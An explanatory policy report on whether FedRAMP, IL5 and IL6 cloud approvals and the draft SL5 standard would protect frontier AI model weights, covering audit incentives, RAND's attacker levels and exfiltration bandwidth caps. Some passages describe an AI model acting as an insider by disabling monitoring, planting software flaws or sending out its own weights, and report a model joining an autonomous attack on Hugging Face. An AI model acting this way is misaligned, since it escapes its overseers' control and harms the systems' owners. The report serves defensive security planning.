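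The experiment covered 473 factories. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements unannounced. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed.

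A second inspector can easily repeat a pollution reading, but it is much harder to judge whether someone searched hard enough for a hidden flaw, so the 29% figure can't serve as an estimate for FedRAMP. The study shows that accreditation rules alone may not stop auditors from favoring the clients who pay them. GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, told ProPublica that its system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations.

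### What studies of certification have found

A direct test would compare breaches at FedRAMP-certified services with breaches at similar uncertified services. No auditor, inspector general or academic appears to have published one. The comparison would be difficult because many breaches go unnoticed and government clouds hold data that foreign intelligence services especially want. Companies that can afford certification may also have had better security before they applied.

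The 2022 Act didn't require this comparison either. It required GAO to study what authorizations cost, how agencies monitor cloud services, how often they use authorizations, and what burdens small companies face. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP also authorized many of the packages whose agency reviews GAO had found inadequate, even though details were missing. That is evidence of weak reviews, but it doesn't show how many of the services had serious flaws.

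The best large dataset covers Common Criteria, which has several assurance levels. Janovsky and colleagues found almost no correlation between a product's level and its number of known vulnerabilities (−0.02, where −1 would mean that higher levels always went with fewer vulnerabilities). Products at higher levels tended to have less serious vulnerabilities, but that correlation was modest (−0.28).

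These figures exclude smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws in the public database that the researchers used. They also compare certified products only with one another, so they can't show whether certification itself helps. Demanding reviews can miss hidden flaws in key handling. For example, the researchers identified 16 certified smart cards with ROCA, a flaw in how certain chips generated keys, which let attackers work out the private key.

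The most favorable figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certification for basic safeguards. In 2024 the UK government said that certified organizations were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributes the figure to the company that provides the free insurance that comes with certification.

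The 92% figure is large enough to take seriously, but it isn't proof. Only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate that February, The Record reports, and those that applied may already have been more careful than the rest. A government-commissioned evaluation tried to learn more through a survey with 606 responses, 33 interviews and a comparison survey, according to the UK government. Surveys can show how organizations think certification changed them, but not how many attacks it prevented.

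Self-selection may not matter to an insurer. If certified customers make fewer claims, the insurer can charge them less even if the certificate didn't cause the difference. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory does need to know the cause, because careless organizations wouldn't become careful just by obtaining a certificate.

Research on individual safeguards offers more practical help. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed studies of what works and found that reducing the number of systems attackers can reach was consistently the most effective measure, with fast patching second. They noted that no authority collects such evidence and ranks controls by how well they work. Counting the controls a service has passed gives an effective safeguard the same weight as a marginal one.

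### A useful floor, theater, or something to improve

An authorization is most useful as evidence that a provider meets a minimum standard for preventing ordinary failures. Without an outside reviewer, a provider can leave old software running or forget to collect logs, and nobody may notice. The first illustrative example shows how much even an imperfect review can help with such problems. A buyer who knew nothing else about two similar services would be right to prefer the authorized one.

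After hearing what ProPublica had found about GCC High, Tony Sager, a computer scientist who worked at the National Security Agency for over 30 years, said, "This is not security. This is security theater." He said people had for years equated the FedRAMP process with actual security. "Security theater" fits an approval that reviewers grant without confidence in the service, but it is too strong for the whole program, because nobody has shown that most reviews are that weak.

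Supporters of 20x want to fix the process with more current evidence. When it announced the 2026 rules, FedRAMP promised clearer, more measurable and more reusable evidence. Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, describes the first pilot from the perspective of a security engineer who led several applications. A Rev5 security plan often runs 800 pages or more. For 20x, the engineer's team collected most of its evidence automatically and needed only one or two full-time engineers. FedRAMP aimed to automate at least 80% of the checks, so some remained manual. Teuscher shows that the method can save labor and keep evidence current, but doesn't measure whether it prevents breaches.

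FedRAMP has already used one simple live test on every certified service, which checks whether anyone answers messages sent to the provider's security contact. A paper review could confirm only that the provider had listed one. In 2025, many providers missed FedRAMP's messages about an emergency security order because of badly maintained inboxes, so it began sending test messages every quarter. In July 2026, 652 services responded and 10 did not (FedRAMP, 2026). Seven of the 10 were Class C and three were Class B. FedRAMP emailed the providers repeatedly and asked their agency customers for help before threatening to revoke the certifications.

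Live checks should help most with known flaws. Suppose automated scans lower the chance that a service with an unpatched flaw passes, from 20% to 5%. The chance that an approved service has the flaw then falls from 17% to 5%. The chance of the hidden key-handling flaw would stay near 48% unless someone had written a check for it.

### What to ask for beyond the certificate

A buyer should start with the package itself. Agencies can read it under FedRAMP's rules, while a private company may have to make access a condition of the purchase. These requests would tell a buyer much more than the class does:

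| What to request | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The authorization boundary and a list of outside components | Reviewers may not have tested everything the service depends on |
| The assessor's account of what it examined, how it did so and what remained in dispute | The same approval can follow a deep test or a shallow one |
| The last four quarterly reports | They cover incidents, major changes and vulnerabilities the provider has accepted |
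| Actual repair times for serious flaws, and the systems reachable from the internet | Research supports fast patching and reduced exposure more than most other measures |
| Detailed access logs | A customer may notice an intrusion that the provider has missed |
| A test aimed at the buyer's worst fear, by a tester the buyer chooses | A standard assessment may never try that attack |

The quarterly reports are the easiest of these to obtain, because every certified provider must produce them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that they also include updated advice on configuring the service securely. A buyer should compare several reports, since a vulnerability that appears in all of them has been open for at least nine months.

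A buyer who fears a design flaw will probably learn the most by requesting the targeted test. Suppose a specialist would find the hidden key-handling flaw, if it exists, 70% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If the specialist finds nothing, the chance of the flaw falls from 48% to about 22%, a far larger change than the original approval produced.

An insurer should ask for repair times and past incidents, and should scan the customer's internet-facing systems itself before setting a price. It also needs to know which clouds its customers share, because one flaw in a popular cloud could lead many of them to make claims at once. If insurers recorded each customer's certifications alongside its claims, researchers could use several years of those records to study whether certified services lead to fewer or smaller losses, as long as they accounted for differences between the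 customers.

A regulator has to be especially careful about rewarding the certificate itself. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi 2025) describes an Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they adopt suitable controls, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework. Such a law can encourage companies to adopt basic safeguards. But if a FedRAMP certificate were enough to earn that protection, a provider would have less reason to look for flaws the assessor hadn't tested for.

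Before relying on certificates in this way, a regulator should ask for proof that the assessments find real flaws. M-24-15 already allows expert teams to attack a service during or after its authorization. A regulator could choose services at random for such attacks, assign the testers itself and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. It could also have providers plant realistic flaws in test copies of their services, including a few in key handling, and publish how many each assessment firm found.

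## What authorization would and would not show about a cloud holding frontier weights

A FedRAMP High (now Class D), IL5 or IL6 approval is good evidence that a cloud provider fixes known software flaws, and weaker evidence that it controls its staff and buildings. None of the three requires a test designed around the theft of model weights. They also don't cover copies of the weights that the developer keeps elsewhere.

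### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each group. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and had the experts estimate how feasible each was for each group. It then generally placed a safeguard at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method that the safeguard blocks.

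| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy |
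| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, FedRAMP High compliance, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

FedRAMP High compliance is one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds to those of the three levels below it, so a cloud with a High authorization may still be far from meeting SL4.

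IL6 doesn't appear in RAND's summary of any security level. The closest requirement is at SL5, which includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information in special compartments. IL6 covers information only up to Secret, so even a cloud that met IL6 perfectly would not automatically meet that requirement.

RAND presents its lists as rough guides, and the experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices at frontier AI organizations don't reach SL5.

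### What each approval tests

In the table below, "tested" means assessors must check safeguards aimed at the threat. "Partly tested" means assessors check some relevant safeguards but can pass a cloud that lacks an important one. "Outside" means the review doesn't cover the threat where it would arise. These marks are judgments based on the published requirements, because the assessment reports aren't public.

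| Threat to the weights | FedRAMP High | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Stolen credentials | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Insiders at the AI developer | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| The cloud provider's own staff | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Tampered hardware | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
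| Physical intrusion | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested |
| Bulk copying of weights | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| An AI model acting as an insider | Outside | Outside | Outside |

IL5 and IL6 both start from the FedRAMP High controls, which require providers to scan for software flaws and fix them. These scans find only flaws that somebody has already reported. RAND expects the most capable attackers to know of many flaws that nobody else has found, and a clean scan doesn't show that a cloud is free of them.

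Multifactor authentication should stop a thief who has only a stolen password, but not one who can forge login tokens, as the hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service did. The Class D list still has no control dedicated to the keys that sign these tokens. At IL6, the thief would also need access to a classified network.

If an employee of the AI developer copies weights from a training computer outside the certified cloud, reviewers have no reason to look at that employee's access. If the developer runs the certified service itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Enterprise, the employees who operate it count as the provider's staff, so reviewers have reason to look at their access.

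The FedRAMP list for Class D requires a cloud provider to screen its staff, separate their duties and have procedures for incidents caused by insiders. It omits AC-3(2), the control that requires two people to approve a sensitive action, so a provider can pass even if one administrator could copy a model alone. IL5 and IL6 add citizenship rules and deeper background investigations, which reduce the chance of hiring a spy but do little to limit what a spy could do once hired.

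**Tampered hardware.** Class D includes controls on tampering, inspection and counterfeit parts. An assessor can confirm that the provider inspects its deliveries, but finding a malicious change inside an AI chip would take specialist equipment and probably the manufacturer's help.

**Physical intrusion.** FedRAMP requires locks, alarms, cameras and visitor records. It doesn't require access control vestibules, the pairs of interlocking doors that stop someone from following an employee inside. It also omits the control on emanations, the faint electromagnetic signals that a nearby spy may be able to use to reconstruct data. IL6 gets a higher mark because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency clears the building for classified work. But that clearance doesn't show that the building could withstand every attack on RAND's list, which includes an armed break-in and a military takeover.

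**Bulk copying of weights.** Providers must prevent and test for exfiltration at all three levels, but nothing requires them to test with a file as large as a frontier model or limits how much data can leave. An IL6 cloud has no internet connection through which to send the weights, but they would still fit on a small drive.

An AI model that can write and run code might act as an insider by trying to disable monitoring, plant a flaw in the software it works on, or send out its own weights. Ordinary access limits and logs would catch some attempts. But the reviews are designed for human insiders, who have accounts and backgrounds to investigate, and assessors don't have to test what a model would do with its access.

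### What a model may do to others

Kelley reported that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to ChatGPT Enterprise, which is FedRAMP certified, weeks after one of the models took part in an autonomous attack on Hugging Face. Adding them broke no FedRAMP rule. Even the control list for Class D, a higher class than ChatGPT Enterprise holds, has no control on how an AI model behaves.

A buyer who wants to know whether a model is safe to use therefore needs separate evidence, such as the developer's tests or an outside evaluation. This omission also matters for weight security, because if a model can break into another company's systems, its developer has to consider whether it could break into the systems that hold its weights.

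### The copies outside the boundary

All three reviews cover the systems that handle the customer's data. A developer's weights are usually in several places, and most of those places are outside any authorization boundary.

RAND considered five settings in which developers must protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that other organizations run on their own premises. A certified AI service for the government falls under at most the last two. The developer trains and studies the model before any copy reaches a government region.

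Training alone produces many copies of a model, because the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which record the model's state so that training can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't adequately cover how to protect checkpoints. Some copies may be in even less secure places. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this is likely to become rarer.

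An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much the other copies matter. Suppose a developer has five copies of its weights. The one in a certified government region has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and each of the other four has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that somebody steals at least one copy is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) = about 19.4%

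Making the certified copy impossible to steal would lower the total risk only to 18.5%, while halving the risk to each of the other four would lower it to 10.5%. A developer with a limited security budget should therefore spend it on the weakest copies first, but an approval does not show which those are.

An attacker may not need the weights. A rival state could instead steal researchers' techniques for training better models and use them to build its own. RAND has since extended its five levels to these "algorithmic insights" and identified 44 ways to steal them. Many of the insights are in employees' heads and in research code, so a cloud approval has even less bearing on their security than on that of the weights.

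### What the SL5 draft adds

The most detailed attempt to fill these gaps is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from frontier AI developers. The standard is meant to stop an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts spending years on one operation with up to $1 billion. It concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

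The draft is an overlay on the same SP 800-53 catalogue that FedRAMP uses. It treats most controls from existing high-security baselines as necessary but not sufficient. The complete version will build on IL6, but the task force has left the detailed mapping between IL6 and SL5 to a later revision. *SL5 Control Catalog*, a web tool for browsing the controls, also starts from IL6 and has "different selections as well as new controls".

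The developer would run a network with no outside connections. Within it, small isolated networks called weight enclaves would hold the weights and only the machines that need to read them, such as those that train the model or answer prompts. Only tested and digitally signed code could run in an enclave, so researchers could not log in and run a program they had just written. Experiments that the AI model designs would run in confined machines elsewhere on the network.

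Each enclave would have to fit in one facility and could not connect directly to another enclave. Staff would carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues list the problem as an open question.

The draft requires accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation for AI, to receive data encrypted and to decrypt it only after blocking the host server from their memory. They must also encrypt results before the server can access them. An administrator with full control of the server would then be unable to read the weights.

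Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally assume that nobody attacks the chip physically. An intruder might also chain several permitted operations whose combined output reveals the weights. Because manufacturers must design such protections into the chip, developers would have to agree on them with suppliers years before delivery.

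Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them would need the highest of the draft's five staff clearance levels. Nobody could be alone in the areas that house the network.

The draft's additions are easier to see beside FedRAMP's list:

| Control | On the Class D list? | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | No | Two people approve operations on weights |
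| CM-7(5), approved software only | Yes | Only tested, signed code in enclaves |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Yes | A physical cap on data leaving enclaves |
| SC-7(21), isolating components | Yes | Separate enclaves for systems that read weights |
| SC-8(1), encrypting transmissions | Yes | Encryption between AI chips as well |
| SC-49, separation by hardware | No | The server can't read the chip's protected memory |
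| SC-29, varied technology | No | Encryption devices from two suppliers on links between sites |
| PE-19(1), emanations | No | Shielding against leaked signals |

Four of the eight controls are already on the Class D list, and the draft makes them stricter. The other four are missing from that list.

IL6 adds controls to the Class D list, so some of the controls missing from that list may already apply to a Secret cloud. The promised mapping would show which ones.

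The draft's requirements are stricter than FedRAMP's, but the evidence that a developer meets them could be weaker. The developer's own security chief or site manager would approve the building, whereas government agencies validate the assessment of an IL6 cloud hosted in a contractor's facility. Private companies also can't investigate employees as thoroughly as the government can. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest developers may need government help with vetting.

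The draft counts a misaligned AI model as an insider threat and says many of the defenses it already includes should help, but it doesn't yet have measures specific to such a model. *SL5 Control Catalog* lists "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional addition.

### How a bandwidth cap would work

Under SC-7(10), a FedRAMP provider chooses its own measures against exfiltration. The SL5 draft keeps that control and adds a limit, enforced by hardware, on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit would hold even if an intruder controlled the software and nobody noticed. The time a thief needs is:

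time = size of the weights in bits ÷ speed of the link in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it out over a 1 gigabit per second link takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. For the same theft to take a year, the link could carry only about 250 kilobits per second, 4,000 times slower.

The cap also slows legitimate traffic. The last column below assumes that each user receives 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token.

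| Speed of the link | Time for one terabyte to leave | Users who could receive answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 625 |
| 250 kilobits per second | About a year | About 156 |

A research team or a small classified office could work within the slowest limit, but a popular public chatbot could not. The draft therefore assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and it calls for other controls where that isn't so. It sets no figure for the cap, because the right one depends on the attacker and the size of the model. Developers could save capacity by removing a model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only summaries of results.

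At Tidewater Archive, the invented company that stores court files, a tester got 200 gigabytes of dummy files out in 40 hours without setting off an alert. The same upload would have taken 74 days over a 250-kilobit-per-second link, whether or not the company had set up any alerts.

A thief could cut the year to about three months by compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4, usually with some loss of model quality. A second link with the same limit would halve the time again, so the cap has to apply to all exits together. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the draft combines it with two-person rules and controlled doors.

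The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The table suggests that either view can be right, depending on the use.

### RAND's inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes an SL5 data center that would only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses one-way links to control the flow of data. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components and the protocols between the parts behave as intended. They would also leave out every feature the facility doesn't need, to give attackers less to exploit.

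RAND says developers could build such a center today with proven technologies. This is more optimistic than its 2024 conclusion about SL5, but it applies to a much narrower task. RAND recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and advises starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

The recommendation is narrow because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make the center harder to use and maintain. A model there probably couldn't browse the live web, and engineers couldn't quickly install a faster version of the software that runs it. Repairs would have to wait for authorized staff.

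The design also protects only trained models. The developer must train the model in another data center, where a thief could steal the weights before they reach the secure one.

### Proposals for AI-specific standards

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. NIST published a first step toward them in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) names model theft as a major threat and mentions that some high-security centers could limit how fast data enters and leaves through their gateways.

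Their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related project. Several of the threats that the existing approvals test only in part fall into those omitted areas, so the draft can't yet serve as a complete standard for protecting weights.

The draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, says the draft may still become part of federal contracts, as SP 800-53 did through FedRAMP. The public comment period closed on September 25.

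Congress has taken a similar route for military suppliers. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it buys. The framework is to address risks such as insiders, supply chains and theft, and to extend the department's existing security schemes for contractors. It would apply to AI developers through their military contracts, so it would not bind a developer that sells nothing to the department.

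In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, argues for a much larger government role. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The proposal begins with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. They could also take in a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after training. Full-scale centers would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

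Nevo also wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. These testers would have the skills of the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop and would not depend on the provider for income. None of the existing approvals guarantees evidence from such testers.

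### Whether to build on IL6

The best argument for starting from IL6 is that it already exists and protects information that foreign intelligence services want. IL6 clouds have isolated networks, cleared staff and government-inspected buildings. A developer that wrote its own rules could easily forget something ordinary, such as disabling the accounts of former employees. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that AI companies now either treat their sites as traditional data centers or improvise controls, with no consistent basis for checking them. It recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven baseline.

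Starting from a known baseline also saves time, because assessors and engineers already understand SP 800-53 and an overlay shows them what is new. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so a developer that waited for a perfect AI standard might finish too late.

The strongest argument against IL6 is that it was designed for a different purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, were not designed for AI training. These standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a data center, while a training cluster moves enormous amounts of data between its own chips, often too fast for security tools to inspect. A developer could spend years meeting IL6's requirements on backups and classified paperwork and still have no cap on outgoing data and no protection for its chips.

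IL6's rules on customers, citizenship and clearances also make it a poor fit for a private developer. A developer that copied the controls for its own data center would not get the approval, or the government inspections and clearances that account for much of IL6's value. Because IL6 covers information only up to Secret, the SL5 draft has to take its building rules from the standards for more sensitive intelligence work.

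IL6 is more useful as a set of controls than as an approval. A developer loses little by using the controls as a checklist while it works on enclaves, chips and bandwidth caps. But an IL6 provisional authorization does not prove that weights are safe, because a cloud can earn one without anybody having tried to steal a model from it. RAND's SL4 list includes repeated attempts at such theft, both automated and manual, and a cloud provider could begin them now with a terabyte of dummy weights.
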